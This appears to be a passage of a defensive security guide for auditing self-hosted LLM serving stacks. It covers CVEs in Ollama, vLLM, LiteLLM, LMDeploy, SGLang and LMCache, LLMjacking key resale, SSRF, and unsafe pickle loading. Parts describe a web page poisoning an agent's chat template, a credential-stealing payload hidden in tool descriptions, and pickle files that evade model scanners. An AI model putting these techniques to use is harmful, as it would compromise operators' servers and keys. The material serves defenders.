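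In their demonstration, one visit to a web page gave the researchers access to the whole Ollama API. They altered the template that arranges messages before the model reads them, and the agent's later answers contained a marker they had planted, even though the agent sent its own instructions each time. NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and networks, but the model server was outside the sandbox, so the attack did not need to break it. *CVE-2024-28224* (2024) describes an earlier DNS rebinding flaw in Ollama versions before 0.1.29.

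NVIDIA fixed the NemoClaw flaw, CVE-2026-65105, in August 2026, but published accounts conflict on which version contains the fix. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so administrators should look for the specific code change. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) gives 0.0.35 as the fixed version for macOS and Linux and says that Windows had no fix, but it is a weaker source, apparently an automated summary of a press report.

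The severity score is also questionable. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.1, and the copy of the record in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* lists the integrity impact as "none", although the researchers had changed the model's configuration. The listed values do produce 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. Changing the integrity impact to "high" raises the score to 8.8, so an organisation that ranks repairs by score alone would place this one too low.

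A password does not necessarily solve the problem. Oasis Security (2026) reported a related attack on OpenClaw, the agent that NemoClaw installs. OpenClaw's gateway listened only on loopback and required a password, but it did not limit login attempts from local connections, so a web page could try hundreds of passwords per second. After a correct guess, the gateway approved the new device without asking the user.

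To test a local service, the analyst sends a request whose Host header names an outside site and checks that the service refuses it. The analyst also enters wrong passwords from the same machine to see whether the service ever slows down or stops accepting attempts. eSecurity Planet recommends keeping Ollama on loopback unless wider access is necessary. That is good advice for most users, but it would break a setup like NemoClaw's, where a container has to reach the engine. A proxy that requires a long random key is more useful there, because the attacker's page does not have the key and could not practically guess it, even without a limit on attempts.

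### A connection test that starts programs

The LiteLLM gateway can connect language models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call other software. Two preview routes let users test a new tool connection before saving it. Some MCP tools run as programs on the gateway's machine, so to test one, LiteLLM started it using a command taken from the request. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) quotes the developers' explanation that the routes required only a valid key and did not check the user's role. Even the lowest-ranking user could therefore run any command with the gateway's privileges, on the machine that held the organisation's provider keys.

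The advisory in Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026), dated 25 April 2026, adds that the route for saving a connection already required an administrator. The developers had overlooked the route for testing a connection, which had the same power. An analyst who reviews routes by name could easily make the same mistake, since "test connection" sounds harmless. The analyst should therefore record what the server does when it handles a request to each route, including any program it starts and any address it contacts.

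An attacker could avoid needing a key by combining the LiteLLM flaw with BadHost (CVE-2026-48710), a flaw in Starlette, the library LiteLLM uses to handle HTTP. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that the two can be combined. According to UMBRASEC, a small security site, a malformed Host header could make the access check examine a different path from the one the server then executed. If so, even a correct list of permissions for each route would not have helped, because the check looked up the wrong entry.

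In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and gave federal civilian agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security found no details of the attacks and no confirmation that the attackers were also using BadHost. LiteLLM 1.83.7 restricts both preview routes to administrators. Operators who can't upgrade can block the two routes at a proxy, and they should replace the provider keys stored in the gateway, since an intruder may already have copied them. ITPro lists 1.83.9 as the fix for the two flaws in its report, so upgrading only to 1.83.7 may leave them open.

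### How many systems are exposed

Hammouchi and Lenzini's explanation is that software developers leave isolation to operators, and some operators don't provide it. If they are right, many open servers should be visible from the internet. Two large measurements support this, though they count different things.

In April 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for the ports, page titles and reply headers typical of 15 frameworks. They found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). The paper also gives the total as 320,012, but its counts for the individual frameworks add up to 320,102. The frameworks include chat interfaces and programming notebooks as well as inference engines, so the total is not a count of exposed models.

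A match in FOFA doesn't show whether a service requires credentials, so Hou and colleagues sampled services from most of the frameworks and sent them requests without credentials. Of the 384 Ollama services sampled, 309 (80%) answered. If the sample was representative, about 119,000 to 131,000 Ollama servers accepted requests without credentials. Only 10 of 362 vLLM services (3%) answered. Keys and proxies probably account for some of that difference, but the measurement can't distinguish protected vLLM engines from pages that merely looked like vLLM.

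The results for individual Ollama routes also call for caution. The route that lists models answered on 75% of the sampled services, text generation on 57% and deletion on 28%. Hou and colleagues interpret the lower figures as partial lockdowns. Ollama has no access control on any of these routes, so a lockdown would require a proxy that blocks some routes and allows others. A simpler explanation for some failures is that the request named a model the server didn't have. The route that reports Ollama's version number answered in only 2% of cases, and few operators would block it while leaving text generation open.

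SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published with Censys in January 2026, tracked only Ollama and recorded a cumulative total of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Of these, 36% appeared in only one observation, while 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The 23,000 is the better estimate of how many open servers an attacker could rely on from week to week. In May 2026, The Hacker News reported that Ollama's file-loading flaw probably affected over 300,000 servers, but it didn't explain how they were counted, so we can't conclude from it that the number has grown since the earlier measurements.

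SentinelLABS also found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability of a model to request actions from other software. It treats tool calling without authentication as the most severe risk in its data. But a host can advertise tool calling because its model supports it, even if the operator has not connected any tools.

Scans of this kind have several limitations, including duplication. In Hou and colleagues' data, 6,206 services shared one domain name and only two IP addresses. The researchers attribute such clusters to many installations copying the same prebuilt software, though a web server that gives every visitor the same page could produce a similar result. In SentinelLABS's data, a home computer may count as several hosts if its internet provider changes its address.

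Decoys may also inflate counts of exposed services. Hammouchi and Lenzini's InferD is a honeypot, a fake system that records what intruders do. It imitates nine self-hosted AI services on one machine without running any models, and a scanner might count it as nine exposed services.

A scan also can't show why a server is open. Some open servers are public demonstrations, and others are experiments with nothing on them worth stealing. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the hosts it found, depending on the method, so asking their owners would have been difficult. Scans also miss every server exposed only within an organisation, so the insurer's management port would not appear in either study.

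### What reaches an exposed server

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD, a decoy, on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It answered every request with prewritten replies and executed nothing. The first probes arrived within hours, and by the end it had logged 24,192 requests from 2,342 source addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Most of the traffic was reconnaissance, since 64% of requests asked only for the list of models or the server's front page, and many sources belonged to known scanning services.

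The serious attempts came from three sources, which sent 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM. Each request carried a program that would have searched the machine for credentials. It would have looked for about 80 named settings that typically contain keys for model providers, cloud platforms and payment services, then tried to use the machine's own cloud identity to open the organisation's stores of secrets. A second version, which appeared three days later, could also search Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters.

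The program would have returned the stolen credentials inside LiteLLM's normal reply to a connection test, disguised as the description of a tool in the list of tools. Many organisations watch for unusual outgoing connections as a sign of intrusion, but the program would not have opened one to send out the credentials. A defender would have had to inspect the content or size of the server's replies, or notice that the gateway had started an unfamiliar program.

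The attackers were probably using a published weakness on servers whose operators had not yet upgraded, although Hammouchi and Lenzini say the pattern matched no single known vulnerability when they captured it. The requests used the same two preview routes as CVE-2026-42271, and the advisory for that flaw had appeared in April, before the decoy went online. Upgrading to LiteLLM 1.83.7 would have closed those routes to anyone without an administrator's key.

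Hammouchi and Lenzini ran one server for eight weeks, which is enough to show that an attack exists but not how common it is, and they make no claims about attackers in general. Their decoy, InferD, also imitated services that check keys, and they had prepared false keys for thieves to find. Nobody used one, because the keys were not yet circulating anywhere thieves look. The decoy therefore recorded attacks on open ports but almost nothing about attackers who already hold valid keys.

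### Stolen and resold access

Evidence about those attackers comes mainly from companies that investigate break-ins. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, a practice it called LLMjacking. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) reports Sysdig's estimate that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day. The thieves first checked what each credential permitted without running real queries. The software they used suggested that they planned to sell access through a relay, which lets customers use the model without seeing the stolen key.

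By November 2026, stealing and reselling API access had become an organised trade. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated that year. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some groups break into companies and others run services that collect and resell stolen access. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. That is about two dollars per call, so the buyers were probably sending long inputs to expensive models.

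One group collected keys from public code repositories and checked them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, so a spending alert would have missed the theft when it happened. In several incidents, the intruders used stolen credentials to switch on AI services that the victim had off, so a diagram of those companies' systems might not have included a language model. The analyst should therefore also list which cloud accounts have permission to enable models, and Mandiant advises monitoring for such changes.

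Intruders also used a flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on a thief who kept creating and deleting accounts to get around request limits.

The security company CrowdStrike reports a similar case from May 2026. According to Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, the intruder started with a long-term key that had no access to the models, then obtained temporary credentials and higher permissions. The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud provider slowed the traffic. Many of the requests appeared to come from paying customers of a resale service.

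Google and CrowdStrike both sell protection against these attacks, and they see only the victims who call them in. Their cases show how the thefts work and how large the bills can be, but not what share of stolen keys is resold or how many companies lose smaller amounts without noticing.

### Comparing the remedies

An operator can choose among five main controls, and each one stops different failures.

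| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A key for every caller | Strangers on open ports, and web pages that attack local services | Stolen keys, and routes that ignore the caller's role |
| Mutual TLS between gateway and engines | Direct requests to an engine from other machines | Bad requests that arrive through the gateway |
| Authorization on every route | Ordinary users who try administrative functions | Stolen administrator keys, and flaws such as BadHost |
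| Short-lived credentials | Later use of old keys from code repositories | Fast theft, and intruders who can issue new credentials |
| A separate management network | Office computers and customers' requests that reach model loading | Intruders who are already on that network |

Keys are the easiest control to add, but they are also the easiest to lose because developers paste them into code. A server that receives a copied key can't tell who sent it. Mutual TLS is stronger between machines. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity, with a digital certificate. In mutual TLS the client also proves its identity, using a private key that it never sends. An engine can then accept connections only from the gateway. However, someone has to issue, renew and revoke a certificate for each machine, which is manageable for a gateway and a few engines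 but much harder for hundreds of partner garages.

Authorization on every route would have prevented LiteLLM's problem with the connection test. It works best when the server refuses all requests by default and developers have to open each route, since a route they forget then stays closed. BadHost illustrates why authorization shouldn't be the only control. If the authorization check and the server can match the same request to different routes, the operator also needs a control outside the program, such as a proxy that blocks the dangerous routes for all outside callers.

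Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. But at the rate in Google's Jet Night case, a thief could spend over $120,000 with a credential that lasts an hour, so the operator also needs a spending limit that stops requests. In CrowdStrike's case, the intruder used a long-term key to obtain temporary credentials. Short lifetimes achieve little while such a key can still produce new credentials.

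A separate management network works for engines that load models through a dedicated port, as the insurer's do. It isn't enough by itself for Ollama, which answers prompts and replaces models on the same port, so a firewall that filters by port must allow both or block both. Ollama's operator needs a proxy that reads the path of each request and forwards only requests for the routes that customers use.

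The insurer could start with a firewall rule that blocks the office network from reaching the management port, which removes the most dangerous access. It could then add mutual TLS between the gateway and the engines. The garages could keep using API keys, with an expiry date and a spending limit on each key. Each employee would have a separate key, so that the insurer can revoke one person's access without cutting off the whole garage. After each change, the analyst should send the requests in the first table again from the same machines, because a configured firewall rule may not apply to the intended port.

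## Checking what requests and model files can do to the server

A request with a valid key can still have unsafe contents. At the insurer, a garage with such a key may upload photos that a policyholder took and repair reports with text copied from a parts dealer's website. An honest garage can therefore deliver a file that someone else built to break an image decoder. The analyst treats every field of an accepted request as untrusted and finds out which programs read it.

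### What the server reads before the model does

Images, audio and video arrive compressed, so the server has to decode them. Many decoders are written in C or C++, where a small programming error can let a malformed file corrupt memory. Callers can often send a URL instead of a file, and the server then fetches whatever is there.

Some engines also accept serialized tensors, which are arrays of numbers packed into bytes along with their shape. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that a tensor of a few hundred bytes can declare a shape that takes up hundreds of gigabytes when unpacked. This is one of several ways to exhaust a server's memory. vLLM now checks the declared size against a limit before allocating memory.

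Templates and output schemas are easier to overlook because they look like settings. A chat template, which arranges messages into a prompt, is a small program with conditions and loops. It usually comes with the model, but some servers let a request supply a different one. An output schema specifies the fields an answer must contain, and the engine compiles it into rules about which tokens the model may produce next. The engine also parses the model's output, for example to find tool calls, so anyone who can influence that output can influence the parser's input.

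For each of these inputs, the analyst records which library reads it, the library's version, and which files, keys and network connections the library's process can use. The analyst then sends a test copy of the system damaged or extreme inputs, such as a photo with its second half missing or a schema nested hundreds of levels deep. The server should reject each one with a short, generic error and keep serving other requests. A decoder that passes this test may still have flaws, so it still matters what its process can access.

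### Two flaws in inference engines

Ollama can build a model from an uploaded file in GGUF, a format that holds a language model's weights and settings. The file lists the shape of every tensor, which determines how much data the tensor should have. For example, a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor has 27 numbers, or 54 bytes at two bytes each. Before version 0.17.1, during quantization, which converts weights to a different numerical precision, Ollama multiplied the listed dimensions and read that many numbers without checking that the file contained them. If the listed shape required more numbers than the file contained, Ollama kept reading into adjacent memory and saved what it found there in the new model's file.

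That memory could include API keys, developers' standing instructions and other users' conversations, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw. An attacker could then have Ollama upload the new model to an outside server. Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program from reading past the end of a buffer. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the company that found the flaw, traces it to the one place where Ollama's developers used Go's "unsafe" package, which bypasses that protection.

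The attacker needed only network access to the routes for creating and uploading models, which are as open as the rest of Ollama's API. Cyera says Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but MITRE says the default is loopback, which fits the NemoClaw case better.

Version 0.17.1 requires that, for every tensor,

offset + size ≤ length of the file,

where the offset is the position at which the tensor's data starts. It also checks the length again just before the conversion. Besides the usual loopback setting or proxy, operators who can't upgrade can block outgoing connections to unknown servers. If a vulnerable server was reachable from the internet, its operator should also replace any keys in its environment. To test the fix, the analyst can cut the end off a valid model file and upload it to a test copy, which should refuse it.

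The vLLM flaw CVE-2026-22778 combined two faults in how vLLM handled media, according to the project's own advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces. The first fault leaked a memory address. When a caller sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which contained the address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which addresses to target. The leak reduced the number of possible addresses from 4 billion to about 8, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). The second fault was a heap overflow, which writes past the end of a block of memory, in the JPEG 2000 decoder of the libraries that vLLM used for video. An attacker who combined the two faults could run commands on the server by submitting the URL of a specially made video.

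The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, and only on servers running a video model. A default installation requires no key, and setting one did not prevent the attack, which also worked through a route that vLLM's key check doesn't cover. Upgrading to 0.14.1 fixes the flaw. The analyst can send a damaged image to confirm that the error message no longer reveals internal information. The inventory should also list the decoding libraries and their versions, because the overflow was in a library, not in vLLM's own code.

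### Addresses that the server fetches

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Internal databases and control panels that block outside connections may accept connections from the server.

LMDeploy, a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves language models that can also read images. It fetched image addresses in requests without checking whether they pointed inside the operator's own network. After the flaw became public in April 2026, Sysdig put a decoy running a vulnerable version online. Its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that an attacker reached the decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database.

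The attacker made 10 requests in eight minutes. The first was an attempt to make the decoy fetch an "image" from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get its own temporary credentials. Later requests targeted ports commonly used by databases and administrative interfaces. Requesting an image from a database causes an error that can reveal the database is there. Another request pointed to an outside server, which would have let the attacker see whether the machine could reach the internet.

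Sysdig observed one attacker on one decoy, so the case doesn't show that any real operator lost credentials. The company also argues that language models help attackers turn advisories into working attacks faster. That is plausible, but the recorded requests can't show whether this attacker used a language model.

LMDeploy 0.12.3 checks addresses before fetching them. Sysdig's most useful additional advice is to protect the credentials by requiring IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service. IMDSv2 requires a session token, which a program must obtain with a different kind of HTTP request, so an image loader that can only fetch addresses can't get one. Sysdig also recommends allowing outgoing connections only to model storage and logging services. This would stop a service from fetching images from addresses that customers supply, unless a separate proxy did the fetching. The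 insurer can turn off fetching altogether because its garages upload their photos directly.

Address checks are easy to get wrong. vLLM lets operators list the domains it may fetch media from, and its guide recommends turning off redirects, since a permitted site could redirect the request to an internal address. The open-source vulnerability database OSV describes a flaw in *PYSEC-2026-2020* that bypassed the domain list. vLLM parsed the address with one program to check the domain, then passed the original text to another program to fetch. If the two parsed it differently, vLLM could approve one site and contact another. In the entry's example, an attacker sends false cache reports to an internal management program and destabilises the system.

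GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes another case, in which the code for one family of models fetched URLs and opened local files directly, bypassing the shared checks. Three earlier advisories had covered the same kind of flaw, but the patches did not fix this code.

To test for SSRF, the analyst runs a small web server at an internal address and submits that address in every field that accepts one. The analyst repeats the test for each model and media type, then tries to reach the server through a redirect from a permitted domain. The server should receive no requests. For continuous monitoring, Sysdig says that inference processes should normally make no connections to loopback or private addresses. That rule is too strict for a deployment whose workers communicate over a private network, so its operator has to list the expected connections and set alerts for any others.

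### How loading a model file can run code

According to Zhou and colleagues, a supply chain attacker typically aims to plant a hidden behaviour in the model or to compromise the machine that hosts it. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, makes the second aim easy. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Python rebuilds a pickled object by executing the instructions in the file in sequence. These instructions can import a function by name, call it with arguments from the file, or change existing objects.

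A pickle file restores a table of weights by importing the function that builds tensors and calling it with the right numbers and shape. But pickle doesn't limit files to such functions, so a malicious file can import one that runs operating system commands with the server's permissions while the model is loading. The same file can contain a working model, so testing the model's answers might reveal nothing. Engines that exchange pickled objects between their own workers face the same danger inside the cluster.

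Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. These included repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Some of the 929 may offer the same weights in another format, in which case users don't have to load a pickle file.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, removes this danger because it has no instruction for importing or calling a function. A safetensors file has a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves.

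Other risks remain when the weights are in safetensors. A model with an unusual architecture may come with its own Python loading code, which runs no matter how the weights are stored. The chat template is also a program, and it can do more than format text if the server doesn't restrict what templates may access. A changed template can also alter the model's behaviour. Bugs in the parser are another risk. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classified GGUF as having no known risk of code injection. The malicious GGUF file in the Ollama flaw ran no code, which is consistent with that classification, but it still exposed the server's memory.

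Some files that contain code are stored outside the model store. vLLM keeps a cache on disk that includes compiled parts of models, and it loads the contents without checking whether anyone has changed them. Its guide warns that anyone who can write to the cache directory may be able to run code on the server. The analyst should therefore check who can write to this directory as well as to the model store.

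### What scanners find and miss

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from model files and from the scripts that load datasets, traces how data moves through the code, and checks for known malicious patterns. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, it found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and others stole passwords saved in browsers.

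That is about one malicious model in 7,700. The true rate may be higher, because MalHug can count only what it detects and it examined only certain file types. The dataset scripts were dangerous because Hugging Face's standard loading function ran them by default at the time of the study, so a user who thought they were only downloading data could run a stranger's program.

Most scanners look for the names of dangerous functions, and attackers can get around this. *PickleBall* (2025) shows two ways to get past ModelScan, a well-known scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions. One test file used a file-writing function that wasn't on the list. A second reached a forbidden function through a module that ModelScan allowed. ModelTracer, which runs the file and monitors what it does, caught the second file only after the forbidden function had run.

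Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan and two other scanners, PickleScan and Fickling, on newer evasions. One set of malicious files packaged the pickle data in ways that machine learning software could open, but none of the three scanners could scan any of them. Another set used a pickle feature that replaces function names with numbers. By changing the table that matches numbers to functions, a file can call a dangerous function without naming it directly. ModelScan passed every file in this set as safe, Fickling could not scan them, and PickleScan flagged them all.

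PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has the opposite weakness. It wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%). At that rate, if one file in 7,700 were malicious, an operator would investigate more than 1,900 harmless files for each malicious one. The real ratio for pickle files is probably lower, because MalHug's count also included models in safer formats.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tracks each pickle instruction without running dangerous ones, then checks how the file uses the functions it imports. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the same operator would investigate about 54 harmless files. But the researchers assembled the test set themselves and included the numbered-function attack they had discovered. Attackers who study DITTO may find evasions that the set doesn't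 contain.

### Choosing controls for files and media

| Control | What it costs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only formats without code | Some models need conversion or replacement | Offer the loader a harmless pickle file, then the same file with a safetensors extension. It should refuse both. |
| Verify signatures | Suppliers have to sign their files, and someone has to manage the keys | Change one byte of a signed file and try to load it |
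| Scan files | Staff have to investigate false alarms | Package a harmless file that should trigger an alert in every archive type the loader accepts |
| Convert files in a sandbox | A separate machine, and a comparison of the model's answers before and after | Load a harmless file that tries to write outside the sandbox and contact a test server |
| Decode media in a separate process | Extra delay, and memory for copying images | Crash the decoder and see whether other requests continue. Check which files and keys it can read. |

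Allowing only model formats that cannot contain code gives the most protection for the least ongoing work, provided that the needed models are available in those formats. The operator also has to forbid custom loading code, because a model stored in safetensors can still come with code that runs when the model is loaded.

When a model is available only as a pickle file, it may help to use a restricted loader, which refuses to call any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, a common machine learning library, has one, and *PickleBall* proposes another. These loaders may also reject harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, PickleBall's loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models tested, which detect objects in images. The insurer might well use such a model on photos of damaged cars, so it should test the loader on its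 actual classifier before relying on it.

Conversion in a sandbox works for more of these files. The operator loads the pickle file on an isolated machine without network access or valuable keys, saves the weights as safetensors, and erases the machine. Malicious code may run there, but it can't reach the production servers. It could still alter the weights before the operator saves them, so conversion doesn't guarantee the model's behaviour.

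A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking signatures would fix the insurer's installation script, which accepts anything from the supplier's address. It wouldn't help if an attacker took over the supplier's signing system, and a signature has no effect if the receiving program doesn't check it. The Hacker News reports that Ollama's updater verified the signature of a new version on macOS but not on Windows. On Windows, an attacker who could control the response to an update request could therefore install another program. The insurer should run the altered-file test on every platform that loads models.

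Scanning works best as an additional check before conversion or manual review. A scanner that can't open a file should reject it, since a file it never examined could otherwise pass as clean.

These file controls don't protect the decoder that reads a garage's photos. Running that decoder in a separate process limits the damage if an attacker takes it over, but only if the process can't read the engine's memory or use its keys. The insurer's decoder only needs to receive a photo and return pixels, so it can run without network access. An attacker who exploited a flaw like the one in vLLM would then also have to break out of that process to reach the policyholders' statements.

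### Why patching by CVE number is too slow

Many organisations find vulnerable software by comparing installed versions with a feed of CVE entries. For more than two months after a fix for the Ollama flaw was public, that method could not have detected it. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama's developers shared a fix on 25 February but asked the researcher to obtain a CVE number independently. The researcher warned that users wouldn't know how urgent the update was if the release didn't identify it as a security fix.

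Cyera requested a CVE number from MITRE on 2 March and asked again on 26 March. The request was still unresolved a month later, so Cyera went to Echo, another organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers. Cyera says Echo assigned one on 28 April and published it on 1 May, while MITRE lists 30 April for the reservation and 4 May for publication. Cyera's timeline also includes an event on 29 February 2026, a date that does not exist, so MITRE's dates are safer to use. By those dates, the CVE record was published 68 days after the public fix. During that time, an attacker could read the code change and see which check had been missing.

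CISA's assessment in the record, dated 4 May, lists no known exploitation, so there is no evidence that attackers used the delay. The LMDeploy case shows how little time operators may have once a flaw is widely known. The CVE entry existed before the attack, but an organisation that checked its feed once a week could easily have been too late. The project had published the advisory in its own repository on 18 April, three and a half days before the attack on Sysdig's decoy, so someone following that repository would have had much more time than someone waiting for GitHub's main database.

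An operator with only a few engines can follow each project's releases and advisories and install updates on a fixed schedule, whether or not the updates have CVE numbers. Frequent updates sometimes break things, so the operator needs a test copy and a quick way to roll back. To check the process, the analyst can pick a past fix such as Ollama 0.17.1 and compare its release date with the date each server received it. The servers also need protection against flaws that nobody has announced. Blocking public access to the model creation route and limiting outgoing connections would both have hindered the Ollama attack before Cyera reported it.

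## Checking the traffic inside the serving cluster

An attacker who takes over one program behind the gateway can try to send messages to the others. In many serving systems those programs act on any message that arrives on the right port, so the analyst has to test the connections between them separately from customers' requests.

### What the machines send each other

A large model often doesn't fit on one GPU. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, several times the memory of a typical data-centre GPU. The operator can divide each layer's calculations among several GPUs, which then exchange partial results, or give each machine a group of layers, so that each one passes its output to the next. Either way, the processes send tensors to one another in every forward pass.

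Some operators also read prompts (prefill) and write answers (decode) on different machines. This keeps one customer's long prompt from delaying another's answer, but the prefill worker has to send its KV cache to the decode worker. For a model with 80 layers and the block size calculated earlier, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt is about 3.3 gigabytes. LMCache's *A KV Cache Management Layer for Scalable LLM Inference* describes an open-source program that transfers such caches and stores them for several engines to reuse. It can send them over ordinary network connections or faster links such as RDMA, which lets one machine access another's memory with little work by either operating system.

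The programs also exchange commands and health data. A scheduler sends workers commands to advance particular requests, and a coordinator may send a cache a command to delete its contents. Workers report their load and whether they are running. The scheduler uses these reports to route new requests, so a false health report could take a working machine out of service.

In many clusters, any container can connect to any other unless the operator forbids it, but developers often assume that only the engine's own processes can reach the ports for these messages. If the language model's workers run code that arrives on those ports, an attacker who takes over the insurer's photo-decoding container can take over a worker, then the others. Each worker's memory holds policyholders' statements and model weights. The gateway can't stop this attack because none of the messages pass through it.

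### How one mistake reached many engines

Many engines send internal messages with ZeroMQ, a library that connects programs through sockets. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. Unpickling a message can run code, just as loading a pickled model file can. If the socket doesn't authenticate the sender, anyone who can connect to it can run code on the worker.

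*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how the security company Oligo found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied some of the code between projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both.

The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. Their developers may have chosen the same function independently, since it is an easy way to send a Python object and, as Lumelsky notes, documentation rarely warns about its risks. An analyst should therefore search an engine's source code for every place it unpickles network data, not only for files copied from a vulnerable project.

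Lumelsky also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. He says some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but doesn't say how many. The scan recognised the bytes that open a ZeroMQ connection, which any software using the library can send, so the total doesn't measure how many engines were vulnerable.

The vendors fixed the problem in different ways. Meta switched to JSON, a text format for data, and Modular switched to msgpack, a more compact data format. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key, so the receiver can check that the sender has the key. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw, but this doesn't protect operators who have chosen to keep the old one. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, and only the higher score counts as critical.

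SGLang had only partly fixed its problem by the time of Oligo's report. In March 2026, Orca Security reported two unauthenticated sockets in optional SGLang features. The maintainers had not responded when Orca published, but CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, now lists version 0.5.10 as fixed. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described another unauthenticated socket in a different SGLang feature. Operators should therefore list the open ports again after turning on a new feature.

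KTransformers, another inference engine, shows how a record's version range can mislead. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), published in April, lists versions through 0.5.3 as vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), published in July for what appears to be the same socket, extends the range to 0.6.3. An operator who upgraded to 0.6.3 after reading only the April record would still have been vulnerable.

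Searching only for ZeroMQ would miss LightLLM's flaw. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), the node that coordinates LightLLM's prefill and decode workers receives data over WebSockets (two-way web connections) and passes it to pickle without authentication.

VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy's engine checked a message's type only after unpickling it, when any code in the message had already run. MITRE's *CVE-2026-76850* adds that a caller could choose the address LMDeploy connected to for these messages. An attacker might therefore make the engine connect to the attacker's own machine, which a rule against incoming connections wouldn't prevent. LMDeploy's developers replaced pickle with JSON.

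### LMCache and the limits of a safe format

LMCache's developers used msgpack, the format used to fix Modular's server, for messages between machines. Msgpack lets developers define their own message types, and LMCache passed one of these to pickle. According to *Lmcache*, a page on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today, the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-105192, lets unauthenticated attackers run code. The socket listens only on loopback by default, but operators who run LMCache across several machines have to give it a network address. The official container images run LMCache as root, so an attacker's code would also have root access in the container.

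vuln.today lists four more flaws from October 2026 that need no credentials. One affects a route that runs scripts submitted by callers, where a guard meant to restrict the scripts can be bypassed. Another involves a management server that listens on every network interface by default. A caller can read credentials from that server's environment, clear the cache, or change a tenant's storage quota so that other tenants lose their cached data. The remaining two let callers tamper with the service that coordinates several LMCache instances, or use a monitoring service to send requests to internal systems.

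It isn't clear which LMCache releases are safe. The tracker lists CVE-2026-105192 as patched but doesn't name a fixed version. It doesn't list the other four flaws, which affect versions through 0.5.5, as patched. LMCache released version 0.5.7.post1 on 12 November 2026, but its release page doesn't mention any of these flaws. Versions after 0.5.5 may still have them, so an operator should look for the relevant code changes and keep all of LMCache's ports on an isolated network.

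### Memory errors and open job interfaces

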